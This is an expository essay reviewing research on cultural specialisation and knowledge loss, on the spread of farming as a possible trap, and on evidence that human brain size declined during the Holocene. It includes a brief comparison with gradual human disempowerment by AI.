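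Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, looked for the connection between population and specialisation in records of 953 societies. They counted how many of eight activities, including pottery, metalworking and boat building, each society left largely to a small minority of specialists. Larger populations left more of these activities to specialists, even after the researchers controlled for related languages and for how productive and predictable the environment was. The result fits the theory, but it can't show whether larger populations encouraged specialisation or specialisation let populations grow.

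Efficiency may not fully explain how people divide labour. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* argues that social norms and power also determine who does what. For example, neighbours can willingly feed a potter from a grain store, but the same store can also feed a ruler who tells the potter what to make.

### The danger of relying on a few specialists

Ben-Oren and colleagues also modelled what specialisation does to a society's total knowledge. In their model, people invent tools at a steady rate, and most inventions disappear immediately. The rest may disappear later, especially if few people know them or if those people already have many other tools to remember. A society's stock of tools stops growing when it loses them as fast as it gains them.

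The researchers then divide some societies into guilds, which are groups of specialists with their own tools. Each guild has fewer tools to remember but also fewer people to remember them. In small societies the lack of people matters more, so specialisation reduces total knowledge. With the model's settings, a society with ten guilds knows more than an undivided one only if its population exceeds 813. A society of 1,000 knows the most with four guilds.

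| Society | Tools without guilds | Tools with ten guilds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, stable environment | about 2,850 | about 3,540 |
| 1,000 people, changing environment (average) | about 2,150 | about 1,700 |
| Population falls from 1,000 to 200 | about 850 | about 170 |

In the second case, the environment switches between two states, and most tools are useful in only one of them. People are ten times as likely to lose a tool while it is useless. This hurts small guilds more because they have fewer people to remember each tool until it is useful again.

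After the population falls, the undivided society keeps about 30% of its tools and the specialised one about 5%. Each guild has shrunk from 100 people to 20, too few to maintain more than a handful of tools. These figures apply to societies that stay small. The model's equation gives nearly the same totals for societies that have always had 200 people, so a society that recovered quickly could lose much less. The survivors might also merge their guilds and teach one another, which this version of the model doesn't allow.

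Other simplifications make specialisation look safer than it is. In the model, all guilds are the same size and lose the same share of their members, whereas a real epidemic could kill every healer in a village. The model also leaves out knowledge that everybody shares, like the 40 common skills in the invented example, which would be much harder to lose.

Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that the Norse settlement in Greenland may be a real case. Specialised farmers settled there in AD 986 and disappeared near the end of the fifteenth century. They numbered several thousand at most, and towards the end they had less contact with other Norse people. The Inuit, who had fewer specialised occupations, survived. This is only a possible explanation, because the two peoples also differed in many other ways.

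### Writing

Writing offers some protection against such losses. In the invented society, a trade's 60 skills would be lost if everyone in the trade died, but a recipe written on a clay tablet would remain. Nobody has to remember the recipe when it isn't needed, either. Readers can also learn from people who are far away or dead, which gives them more teachers to choose from.

But a text contains only what its author managed to put into words, so someone who reads about pottery still has to practise, preferably beside a potter. Reading also takes years to learn. In early Mesopotamia few people could read, so the scribes who looked after written knowledge were another specialised trade that others depended on.

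### Larger brains, then smaller ones

The cultural brain hypothesis predicts that brains grow as long as knowledge accumulates and each individual gains by holding more of it. In the 2018 model, brains can also shrink if a species that relies on copying loses knowledge or copies less accurately. Average brain size also falls when copying first spreads, because copiers can use what solo learners have worked out without needing such large brains. It rises again once most of the population copies.

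Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that this process may help explain evidence that human brains have shrunk in the past 10,000 to 20,000 years, although they add that bodies shrank too. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because the switch from solo learning to copying was surely over long before the end of the Ice Age. Muthukrishna thinks that people depended on cooking, which they had to learn from others, as early as 1.5 million years ago.

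Specialisation is a different explanation, and it doesn't come from the 2018 model, where individuals can differ only in how much they know. The invented example shows why specialisation might permit smaller brains. If each person could learn only 60 skills instead of 100, a society with ten trades would still have 40 + 10 × 20 = 240 skills, more than twice as many as the society without trades. Smaller brains would also save energy. But this doesn't show that brains would shrink, because someone who can learn 100 skills may still be a better potter than someone who can learn 60, and may have more children as a result.

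The theory allows so many possibilities that it can explain almost any change in brain size after the fact. Clever animals that live alone don't refute it either. Muthukrishna has written that it predicts two main paths to large brains, a social one taken by humans and a solitary one taken by cephalopods such as octopuses. The growth of the human brain also fits a rival theory, described in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, that people evolved larger brains as they competed to outwit one another.

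The theory makes some predictions that could fail. For example, brain size and group size should be more closely related in species that copy more. Much of the evidence for this existed before the model, so data on species that nobody has yet compared would be a better test.

If human brains shrank recently because people lost knowledge, they should have shrunk most in small, isolated populations. If specialisation was responsible, they should have shrunk most in large societies with many trades, and only after those trades developed. A decline that was already under way among foragers with few specialists would count against specialisation as the main cause.

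## Why did farming spread, and could people go back?

Farming made it easier for people to specialise, but it may have made life worse for those who took it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it a trap in his 2014 book *Sapiens*. He argues that people worked a little harder for a little more food and then had more children to feed, and that by the time the drawbacks were clear, nobody remembered another way to live. If Harari is right, farming is a precedent for gradual disempowerment, in which people also lose control through a long series of sensible decisions. But the comparison works only if farming spread without making people better off and they later couldn't give it up.

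### Work and health

The economist Samuel Bowles tested whether farming spread because it was a better way to get food. Bowles (2011), *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared recent foragers with recent farmers who used hand tools and mostly had plenty of land. For the farmers, he divided the edible calories by all the hours of work needed to produce them, including threshing, grinding, and growing grain that later rotted or was used as seed.

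Foragers obtained 1,662 kilocalories an hour on average and farmers 1,041, or 63% as much. At these rates, a day's 2,500 kilocalories would take an hour and a half of foraging or almost two and a half hours of farming. Farmers also wait months for their food and depend on few species, so one bad season can ruin a village. Adjusting for both drawbacks lowers farmers' hourly return to 58 or 59% of foragers'.

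The first farmers probably did even worse than this. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers had. People can eat only 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn, an early kind of wheat, but 76% of a harvest of modern einkorn. Recent foragers mostly live on poor land that farmers left to them. But Bowles had little data on foragers, whose returns varied widely. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time according to one statistical test, but almost 8% according to another. Bowles's figures are therefore good evidence that early farmers had no clear advantage, but a poor guide to exactly how much worse they did.

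Skeletons provide some evidence about health, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that people usually became shorter after they took up farming. It attributes this to famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. But in Europe many early farmers were descended from immigrants, who might have been shorter for genetic reasons.

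To separate these causes, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both DNA and a height estimated from bones. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic effects to estimate a person's genetic tendency to be tall. After adjusting for these scores, they found that people of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers. A gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Adjusting for ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.82 cm, which would appear by chance 12% of the time.

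This evidence is weak because only 23 of the skeletons came from before farming, and the scores explained only about 8% of the variation in height. Marciniak and colleagues also mention that an earlier study by Cox and colleagues, with data on more than a thousand skeletons, found similar average heights among the last European foragers and the first farmers. A modest loss of height in Europe is plausible but not firmly established.

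The loss was not permanent. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, Iron Age people were 3.27 cm taller, relative to their scores, than Neolithic people. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 skeletons from central and southeastern Europe and describe a gradual recovery that took 6,000 years, or about 240 generations. The people who benefited from the change were therefore born long after those who were harmed by it.

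### Leisure among the Agta

The Agta of the northern Philippines allow a more direct comparison. People in some camps live almost entirely by foraging, while those in others also do farm work, mainly in their neighbours' rice fields. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues (2019) recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing at four times each day, for a total of 10,706 observations.

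Agta adults spent about a third of daylight hours at leisure. They had less leisure in camps where non-foraging work made up a larger share of the work done outside camp. The researchers' estimates imply that where that share is 80%, people spend about 15 percentage points less of the day at leisure than in a camp where people only forage. The difference is about 22 points for women and too small to distinguish from chance for men. In its summary of the study, the University of Cambridge said that Agta who mainly farmed worked outside camp for about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who foraged.

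Ten camps are a small sample, and unlike prehistoric foragers, the Agta trade about half their meat and fish for rice and other goods. A kilogram of meat buys rice with about two and a half times as many calories, so foragers who had no farmers to trade with would have had to work longer for the same food. It is also unclear whether extra work usually falls on women. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* compares many societies and finds that men's work rises from about 45 to 55 hours a week as they move fully into commercial labour, while women's stays near 55. That study is about paid work, though, not farming itself.

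### More births and more deaths

Populations grew after farming began, even though people seem to have been less healthy. Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers*, found both effects among the Agta. They tested the blood of 345 people and found more viral and worm infections in more settled camps, where more children also died. But women who settled down and took part in farming had so many more births that they still had greater reproductive success.

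Farmers may have had more children for several reasons. A mother who rarely moves camp has less need to carry small children, so she can have the next one sooner. Grain is also rich in energy, which makes pregnancy more likely. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that the bodies of early farmers in the prehistoric Mediterranean may have put less energy into growth and more into having children.

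An invented example shows how much a small difference can matter. Suppose that women in a foraging group have five children on average, of whom 40.5% live to become parents. Women in a farming group have six, of whom 35.5% do. The farmers lose more children, nearly four each instead of three. But they also raise 2.13 children who become parents, compared with 2.03 among the foragers. If a generation lasts 25 years, the foragers grow by about 0.05% a year and the farmers by 0.25%. Each group starts with 1,000 people:

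population = 1,000 × e^(growth rate × years)

| Years | Foragers | Farmers | Farmers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 500 | 1,280 | 3,490 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1,650 | 12,200 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 2,720 | 148,400 | 98% |

Farming becomes normal in the example only because farmers have more descendants. Nobody changes their way of life or attacks anyone, and the result would be the same even if every farmer were hungrier than every forager. A difference of one surviving child for every ten women is far too small for anyone to notice at the time.

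No real population grows this steadily. Page and French (2020), in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography*, explain that forager populations hardly grew over the long run in prehistory, yet recent foragers have grown by about 1% a year. At that rate, 1,000 people would become 22 million in 1,000 years. Page and French think prehistoric groups also grew quickly at times and then crashed or died out. Farmers could therefore have spread partly because they recovered faster from crashes or died out less often, which we can't tell from birth rates alone.

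The link between farming and births is also less regular than the example implies. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) covers 10,250 women in 27 societies. Societies classified as farming did not have higher fertility than the others. But women who farmed more tended to have more children, by about a third of a child for a typical difference in how much of their activity was farming. Though this pattern did not appear in every society, it suggests that the small advantage in the example is realistic, provided that higher child mortality didn't cancel it out.

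### How the way back closed

Population growth explains why farmers became numerous, but not why any particular family would keep farming if foraging brought in more food per hour. Bowles points out that a family can do some of both. Suppose its best foraging, hunting large animals, brings in 2,500 kilocalories an hour, and its worst, collecting tiny seeds, brings in 700. If a garden yields 1,000 an hour, the family should farm a little instead of collecting seeds, and keep hunting.

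Bowles finds this a convincing explanation of why people started farming, but it makes full-time farming harder to explain, because families give up their best foraging last. Something must have made even good foraging less rewarding, and population growth could have done so. If the village in the example grows and hunts so many animals that an hour's hunting brings in only 800 kilocalories, the garden becomes the better choice, although it yields no more than before. Each family is choosing sensibly, but they are all worse off than their ancestors because hunting now brings in less food.

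*Spread of the cycles* describes a threshold in population density beyond which some farming becomes worthwhile. People can cross back over it if the population falls or wild food becomes more plentiful. Crowding may not have started farming, since there is some evidence that people first took it up while their numbers were falling, but it could still have made farming hard to give up later.

Suppose a valley can feed 500 foragers or 5,000 farmers, and 3,000 people now live there. Any one family can go back to foraging, but if everyone did, there would be food for only one person in six. Foraging skills also decline. Farmers who rarely hunt have few good hunters to learn from, so by the logic of Henrich's model, their children will hunt worse than they do, even if nobody decides to give up hunting.

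Stored food gives people another reason to stay, because a barn full of grain, unlike a forager's meal, lasts long enough to be worth stealing and defending. WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013), a report on Bowles's later work, mentions the liking for ownership in its headline. Bowles had earlier suggested that farming groups may have armed themselves to protect their stores and livestock, and then used their weapons and greater numbers to take their neighbours' land.

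Two neighbouring villages might both prefer to go back to foraging, but the first to do so would need more land and have fewer people to defend it. Unless they trust each other, both will keep farming. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming* describes a model in which farming could emerge without being more productive than foraging.

In this version of the trap, people chose every step without choosing the result. This explains how farming could persist without making anyone better off. It doesn't show that people were unable to leave, and many took a very long time to commit to farming.

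### Thousands of years of choosing

People can domesticate a wild cereal within about ten generations if they harvest and sow it in the right way. Yet Bowles notes that domesticating rice in China may have taken as long as 5,000 years. Many societies also grew some of their food for very long periods without coming to rely on it. The change was also slow in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to Iraq where people first grew wheat and barley. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* treats the change there as a series of small advances in managing plants, and according to *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*, many scholars think it happened differently in different parts of the region.

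The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow make this slowness central to their case against the trap. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), they argue that people experimented with farming for thousands of years while avoiding dependence on it. Some planted crops on land a river had just flooded, which took little work and gave nobody a permanent field to own. Others, including many peoples of California, knew about farming from their neighbours and declined to take it up. Graeber and Wengrow see these as political choices by people who understood the alternatives.

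Some groups also gave up crops they already had. In much of Britain, people largely stopped growing cereals around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their cattle and pigs. On the Great Plains of North America, the Cheyenne left their farming villages and hunted bison after they acquired horses. Polynesian settlers on the cold Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, couldn't grow their tropical crops and lived by fishing, hunting and gathering.

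Farming populations could also collapse. In *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (2013), Stephen Shennan and colleagues roughly estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. In many parts of central and northwestern Europe, the estimated population rose after farming arrived and later fell sharply. They found no link with climate and could only speculate about the cause. Survivors could have foraged on the land each collapse left empty.

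These cases show that farming didn't trap people as soon as they began planting, but not that people remained free to leave. Those who went back had few neighbours, a new source of food such as bison, or no crops that would grow. The British kept their herds, so they only partly went back, and their descendants took up cereals again in the Bronze Age. It is also hard to infer choice from seeds and bones. A group that stopped growing wheat may have preferred hazelnuts, or its harvests may have failed.

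Farming could have started slowly and still become a trap later. Someone who grew a few plants beside a rich marsh in 8000 BC could easily stop, but 5,000 years later a person born into a crowded valley could not. Graeber and Wengrow recognise this problem, and ask how people who had moved so freely between ways of life eventually got stuck in one.

### Grain and the first states

The political scientist James C. Scott looks to the state for an answer. The first states in Mesopotamia appeared about 4,000 years after people there began living in villages and growing crops, he notes in *Against the Grain* (2017). Farming alone therefore didn't produce states, but Scott thinks grain made them possible. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see the crop, estimate its size and take a share. Grain is also easy to measure, store and transport. Cassava,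 by contrast, can stay in the ground for a year or more after it ripens, and a collector who wanted it would have to dig it up.

Officials, priests and soldiers gained power over grain farmers. They took part of each harvest, forced people to work on canals and monuments, and brought in captives from wars. Many of their subjects ran away, and Scott suggests that city walls served partly to keep people in. He also doubts that the collapse of an early state was always a disaster for its subjects, who may have eaten better and worked less after scattering. This is hard to check, because scattered people leave few remains and no tax records.

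Grain and large settlements did not always lead to kings, and kingdoms could arise without grain. In what is now Ukraine, thousands of farmers lived together around 4000 BC in settlements where archaeologists have found no palaces or royal graves. Hawaii's kingdoms relied on taro and sweet potatoes. Scott's argument is better at explaining why grain made taxation easier than at predicting which societies would have states.

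Scott's account also separates dependence on farming from dependence on a ruler, which the idea of a trap tends to combine. A Mesopotamian farmer who could not live without barley might still have been able to leave a king, as long as there was land to farm beyond the king's reach. Scott thinks much of humanity lived outside the effective control of any state until about 400 years ago. Early rulers also needed the people they exploited, because a ruler whose subjects had fled had no harvest to tax. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove the protection people get from this need for their labour.

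### When dependence cannot be undone

A group can leave a system it depends on if its members can survive long enough to build an alternative. For farmers, that depends first on how many of them there are. The 3,000 people in the invented valley could return to foraging without famine by having smaller families until their population shrank to 500. At a decline of 0.5% a year, this would take about 360 years. Meanwhile, their neighbours would have to leave the emptying land alone, and any ruler who lived on their taxes would have to let them go.

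To go back to foraging, people also need to have kept the skills for it. Stored grain might feed a village for a year or two, but learning to hunt or fish well may take many years. Hunting every winter keeps up the skills a village needs to survive a failed harvest or a decision to stop planting. If the villagers had forgotten how to hunt, they would run out of grain before they learned again, even with plenty of animals nearby.

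Dependence on farming becomes practically irreversible when a group could not survive giving it up, even if all its members wanted to and nobody stopped them. Early farmers who still foraged were far from that point, and so were the people of Britain in 3300 BC. People in densely settled grain-growing regions had probably reached it, although they could still change their crops or overthrow their rulers. Humanity as a whole passed it long ago. The world probably had no more than about ten million people before farming, and if foraging could support that many again, it would feed roughly one in 800 people alive today.

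## Did human brains get smaller after the Ice Age?

Most researchers who have compared old skulls with recent ones think human brains have shrunk since the end of the Ice Age. The usual estimate is a loss of 100 to 150 ml, or roughly 7 to 10%. The date of the decline matters as much to the argument from agriculture as its size, because reliance on farming and specialists can't explain a decline that began before farming or was just as large among foragers.

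### How to measure an ancient brain

Brains decay, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. This is slightly larger than the brain because the skull also holds fluid and membranes. Researchers can fill an intact skull with seed or shot and measure how much it held, or they can scan it. The anthropologist Hawks (2011) warns in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* that these methods give systematically different results, so researchers should not combine measurements from different methods without a correction.

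For thousands of skulls, the only published figures are the external length, breadth and height. Researchers average these, subtract the thickness of the bone on both sides and convert the result to a volume. Skulls became thinner in some populations, and Hawks estimates that a 5 mm change in thickness can alter the calculated volume by around 180 ml, more than the whole decline.

Modern adult brains also vary widely in size, from 900 to 2,100 ml according to Discover. Men's are larger on average. *Decrease of Human Skull Size in the Holocene* (Henneberg 1988) gives averages of 1,436 ml for modern men and 1,241 ml for modern women. With those averages, a collection of skulls split equally between men and women would average 1,339 ml, while one that was four-fifths male would average 1,397 ml. If the mostly male collection were the older one, brains would appear to have shrunk by almost 60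 ml without any evolution.

Geography can distort the comparison in the same way. *Brain Size, Cranial Morphology, Climate, and Time Machines* (Beals, Smith and Dodd, 1984) compiled measurements of 5,288 skulls from 122 populations and found that people in warmer climates tended to have smaller brains. Its Ice Age skulls came mostly from Europe, where brains are relatively large today as well. Comparing those skulls with a worldwide modern average therefore exaggerates any decline.

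### Evidence from single regions

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by applying one method to many skulls from one region. Henneberg did this with about 9,500 male and 3,300 female skulls, mainly from Europe and North Africa. Average cranial volume was highest in the Mesolithic, the last period before farming reached Europe, and lowest in modern times. It fell by 157 ml (9.9%) in men and 261 ml (17.4%) in women between those periods.

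The figure for women is hard to accept because it implies that the gap between the sexes more than doubled, from 91 to 195 ml. A simpler explanation would be a small early sample, or a few male skulls misidentified as female. Henneberg also points out that the decline happened during humanity's greatest intellectual achievements, so brain size is a poor guide to cultural change.

Hawks breaks down Henneberg's data for men by period. His figures are somewhat lower than those in Henneberg's summary, but the decline is similar.

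| Period in Europe | Average volume, men (ml) | Change from the previous period (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| Mesolithic | 1,567 | |
| Neolithic and Copper Age | 1,496 | −71 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 | −28 |
| Roman period | 1,452 | −16 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 | −3 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 | −31 |
| Modern times | 1,391 | −27 |

The largest drop coincides with the arrival of farming, but the Mesolithic average comes from only 35 men, compared with 1,017 in the next period. Immigration also means that the two averages may describe different peoples rather than one people whose brains shrank. The decline continued for thousands of years, and a third of it came after the early Middle Ages. Hawks advises caution about such small differences between neighbouring periods, though the overall change is too large for inconsistent methods to explain.

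Hawks found declines of similar size in three other regions. In northern China, men's average volume fell from 1,510 ml about 6,000 years ago to 1,400 ml today. But the ancient samples contain only 10 to 20 skulls each. The result also depends on which living people are used for comparison, because average volume in China today may differ by more than 100 ml between north and south.

Australia offers an especially useful comparison with farming populations because Aboriginal Australians lived mainly by foraging until Europeans arrived. In a study by Peter Brown, average skull capacity fell 9.5%, from 1,405 ml in 19 men from the end of the Ice Age to 1,272 ml in 23 recent men. The samples are tiny, and the older skulls may differ in age by more than 20,000 years. Still, the decline is about as large as Europe's.

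The African evidence is more limited than it first appears. Henneberg and Steyn's *Trends in cranial capacity and shape in Sub-Saharan Africa* covers 961 male and 439 female skulls from south of the Sahara, according to the abstract reproduced by Dienekes (2006). Most of the southern African skulls are less than 2,000 years old, and only 12 come from earlier foragers. Those 12 were larger than the skulls of recent foragers by the equivalent of 100 to 150 ml.

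Ancient Nubia, on the Nile south of Egypt, is an exception. Skulls there became slightly larger and then slightly smaller between about 3,400 and 600 years ago. The Nubians farmed and lived under kings, but Hawks thinks it would be misleading to call this change in skull size a decline.

### Did smaller bodies cause smaller brains?

People with smaller bodies tend to have smaller brains, and Henneberg thought the decline in brain size was merely part of a general lightening of the skeleton. Human bodies did shrink. In *Body mass and encephalization in Pleistocene Homo*, Ruff, Trinkaus and Holliday (1997) estimated the weight of 163 individuals from the size of the hip joint and the breadth of the pelvis, and found that members of the human genus before the Holocene were about 10% heavier than living people.

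Scientific American's *Rambling Road to Humanity*, reporting on the study, gives an average brain mass of about 1,440 g some 75,000 years ago and 1,300 g today. Body mass fell more steeply than brain mass, so people's brains became larger relative to their bodies.

This ratio doesn't show that smaller bodies caused the decline. Within a population, brain size follows body size only loosely, and someone who is 10% lighter usually has a brain much less than 10% smaller. Hawks therefore calculated how much brains should shrink if evolution favoured smaller bodies and brains merely followed. In simplified form, his equation is:

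change in brain volume per kilogram = r × (variation in brain volume ÷ variation in body mass)

Here r is the genetic correlation between brain size and body mass, and the variation in each trait includes only differences due to genes. Hawks didn't know r, so he used the correlation between brain size and body mass in living people, about 0.29. This gives 4.3 ml of brain volume for each kilogram of body mass.

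Average body weight has fallen by less than 5 kg since the late Ice Age, which would reduce brain volume by about 22 ml. A 150 ml reduction would require a drop of more than 30 kg. Height doesn't explain the shrinkage either, because Europeans' average height stayed roughly the same over the past 4,000 to 6,000 years while men's brains shrank by about 100 ml.

Hawks had no skeletons for which he knew both brain and body size, which weakens this test. *Decreases in Brain Size and Encephalization in Anatomically Modern Humans* (Stibel, 2021) used remains with matched brain and body measurements and found that human brain mass fell by more than 5% over 50,000 years. The study covered 25 skeletons from the late Ice Age, 30 from the Holocene and 19 modern autopsies, according to *Brains are getting smaller in modern humans* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021).

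Modern people had smaller brains for their weight, but this was largely because many of them were obese. When Stibel counted only lean body mass, brains and bodies had shrunk in proportion. This result is closer to Henneberg's view than to Hawks's. But a proportional decline doesn't establish that either change caused the other, and 74 people are too few to settle the question.

### A change point 3,000 years ago

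Unlike these studies, *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size* (DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues, 2021) tried to find exactly when the decline began. It used 985 skulls from the past ten million years, starting with fossil apes. Of these, 699 came from the Holocene. It excluded children under ten, whose brains might not have reached full size.

They used a change-point model, which fits a line that can bend. With one bend, the model is:

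log volume = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the bend and b is the slope before it. The last term is zero until T, after which the slope becomes b + c. DeSilva and colleagues first located rough dates at which the average seemed to change, then used a computer to adjust the dates and slopes so that the line fit all the skull measurements as closely as possible.

The best-fitting line changed slope three times. Brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago, and brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. The 95% confidence interval for the last date is 5,000 to 1,000 years ago.

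The slope after the last bend is −17.16 per million years on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Over 3,000 years, the logarithm falls by 17.16 × 0.003 = 0.051, which multiplies the average volume by 10^−0.051, or about 0.89. This is an 11% loss, but the uncertainty is large, and moving the slope by two standard errors in either direction gives a loss of 3 to 19%.

The model accounts for 79% of the variation in the data, but this is only weak evidence that the last bend is real. Most of that variation comes from the large difference in brain size between early apes and modern humans, which any reasonable line would capture.

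A change-point model also can't date a change well without skulls from around the time it happened. A collection might have skulls from 5,000 years ago that average 1,450 ml and skulls from 100 years ago that average 1,300 ml, but none in between. A slow decline that began 5,000 years ago would then fit the data as well as a fast one that began 1,000 years ago.

### The same skulls without a decline

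DeSilva and colleagues' collection had almost the same problem. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, point out that 578 of the skulls are from the last 100 years, while only 23 are between 5,000 and 1,000 years old. Those 23 come from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where farming and complex societies arose at different times. If complex societies caused the decline, it should also have begun at different times in these places, and a pooled collection can't show whether it did.

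The recent skulls are also a problem, because more than half come from Samuel Morton's collection in Philadelphia, and the data don't show which of these people lived in farming societies. Another 165 belonged to Australian foragers. The recent skulls average 1,297 ml, whereas other published averages for modern people range from about 1,340 to 1,460 ml.

Villmoare and Grabowski reanalysed the data in three steps:

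1. They kept only skulls of our own species, which cover the past 300,000 years.
2. They averaged all the skulls from each century, so that the 578 recent ones counted as a single point.
3. They repeated the analysis with the past 30,000 years, for which the record is less patchy.

They then tested whether adding a bend improved the line's fit by more than chance would, and found that it did not. An improvement at least as large would appear by chance 74% of the time over the full 300,000 years and 26% of the time over the past 30,000. The result was the same for the original, unaveraged data. Once the model included the two early bends, an improvement at least as large as that from a further bend would appear by chance 62% of the time. DeSilva and colleagues had not reported such a test.

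This undermines the date of 3,000 years ago. But Villmoare and Grabowski also conclude that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years, which their results don't establish. Their method gives a century with one skull the same weight as a century with 578. Individual skulls commonly differ from the average by about 150 ml, so a few unusual ones can hide a decline of the same size. The paper also reports almost identical slopes for the two periods, with the same margin of error, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

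### What DeSilva and colleagues conceded

In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues accept that too many of their skulls were recent, and that this may have made the decline appear later than it was and hidden earlier changes. They dropped Morton's collection, which people had used to promote white supremacy, and added 144 modern skulls from other sources. They also added 13 skulls from the poorly covered period, redated a large group from New Mexico from 1,000 to 500 years ago, and removed four young Neanderthals and a duplicate.

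They think the decline is real. In the revised data, 136 members of our species from before the Holocene have an average brain size of 1,458 ml, and the difference from Holocene people is much too large to be chance. The difference remains when they substitute other modern collections, including that of Beals and colleagues.

The size of the decline depends on the choice of modern skulls. It is 161 ml with the original modern average of 1,297 ml, and 109 ml with Beals and colleagues' average of 1,349 ml.

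DeSilva and colleagues also show that skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago differ significantly. This supports a decline but doesn't establish when it happened, because the averages would also differ if brains had been shrinking steadily for 15,000 years.

They list about twenty earlier publications that report a decline and find it hard to believe that all are wrong. But the publications are not all independent, because Ruff and colleagues took modern figures from Beals and colleagues, and Hawks reused Henneberg's and Brown's data. One of the most useful is Henneberg's 2004 study of more than 14,000 skulls, which found a loss of 100 to 150 ml during the Holocene, most of it in the last 3,000 years. In Hawks's breakdown for European men, however, less than half of the loss comes after the Bronze and Iron Ages.

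### Newer data

De Caro (2024), in a commentary on *Human brains have shrunk*, found another source of bias. DeSilva and colleagues' data include 25 skulls from Afalou in Algeria, from about 11,500 years ago, and De Caro estimates that 20 were men's. The estimate is partly circular because De Caro infers sex from skull size. If people at Afalou simply had large brains, more of them would look male.

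Without Afalou, De Caro's averages are as follows. The last row combines several large modern collections.

| Years ago | Skulls | Average volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–23,400 | 62 | 1,477 |
| 23,400–11,700 | 74 | 1,444 |
| 11,700–5,000 | 43 | 1,446 |
| 5,000 to just over 100 | 72 | 1,389 |
| About 100 | 10,363 | 1,341 |

The average hardly changes between the end of the Ice Age and the first several thousand years of the Holocene, when farming began in many places. The later fall is unlikely to be chance, so De Caro agrees with DeSilva and colleagues that brains have shrunk in the past 5,000 years. But De Caro thinks this belongs to a gradual decline that may be as old as our species, and fits the averages with a formula:

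volume = 1,241 + 50 × log₁₀(age in years)

The decline in this formula is gradual only on a logarithmic scale. It has brains shrinking by 50 ml between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago, another 50 ml by 1,000 years ago, and 50 ml more by 100 years ago. Each loss is about ten times faster than the one before, so the recent part looks much like the sudden fall that De Caro doubts. The formula closely matches the five averages, but a skull's age explains only about 5% of the variation among individual skulls.

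Stibel's later study, *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* (2022), used a different collection of 298 skulls from the past 50,000 years and found smaller brains in the Holocene than in the late Ice Age. The change seems to have started earlier, about 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed. DeSilva and colleagues report that Ice Age brains in this study were 10.7% larger, about twice the difference Stibel had found with matched skeletons.

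Other recent work adds little about the date. *Craniofacial changes of ancient populations lived in different eras in Anatolia* found that skulls in what is now Turkey became shorter over the centuries, but a shorter skull can hold as much if it is broader or higher. *Why did the human brain size evolve*, a modelling paper, treats the Holocene decline as an observed fact. In its simulation, brains start shrinking about 180,000 years ago and lose only about 20 g.

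### Larger brains in Massachusetts

In one modern population, brains have recently become larger. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of Massachusetts for decades, and *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* compares brain scans of people born between the 1930s and the 1970s. After adjustment for age and sex, the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 ml for those born in the 1930s and 1,321 ml, or 7% more, for those born in the 1970s.

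Participants also became taller, by 1.6 inches (about 4 cm) on average, but the increase was still 77 ml after the researchers adjusted for height. Genetic evolution is too slow to produce a change this large within 40 years. Better childhood nutrition and health are more likely causes, although the participants may also have changed in other ways.

The increase is more than half the usual estimate of the decline since the Ice Age. Hawks had doubted that living conditions could explain much of that decline, partly because twin studies find that genes explain around 90% of the differences in brain size. But such studies compare people who grew up in similar conditions. If conditions improve for everyone, the average can rise even when genes explain most of the remaining differences, as has happened with height. Unhealthy childhoods could therefore explain some of the decline among early farmers,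 or among poor townspeople later.

### Does the date fit farming?

The table compares the main findings. The samples overlap, and the studies measured brain size in different ways.

| Study | Sample | Change in brain size | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henneberg | About 12,800 skulls, mainly from Europe and North Africa | Men −9.9%, women −17.4% | Since the Mesolithic |
| Ruff and colleagues | 163 individuals, compared with living people | About −10% | Over about 75,000 years |
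| Hawks | Earlier data from Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia | Men −100 to −150 ml | Mostly in the past 10,000 years |
| Stibel (2021) | 55 ancient skeletons and 19 autopsies | More than −5% | Over 50,000 years |
| Stibel (2022) | 298 skulls | Smaller in the Holocene | From about 15,000 years ago |
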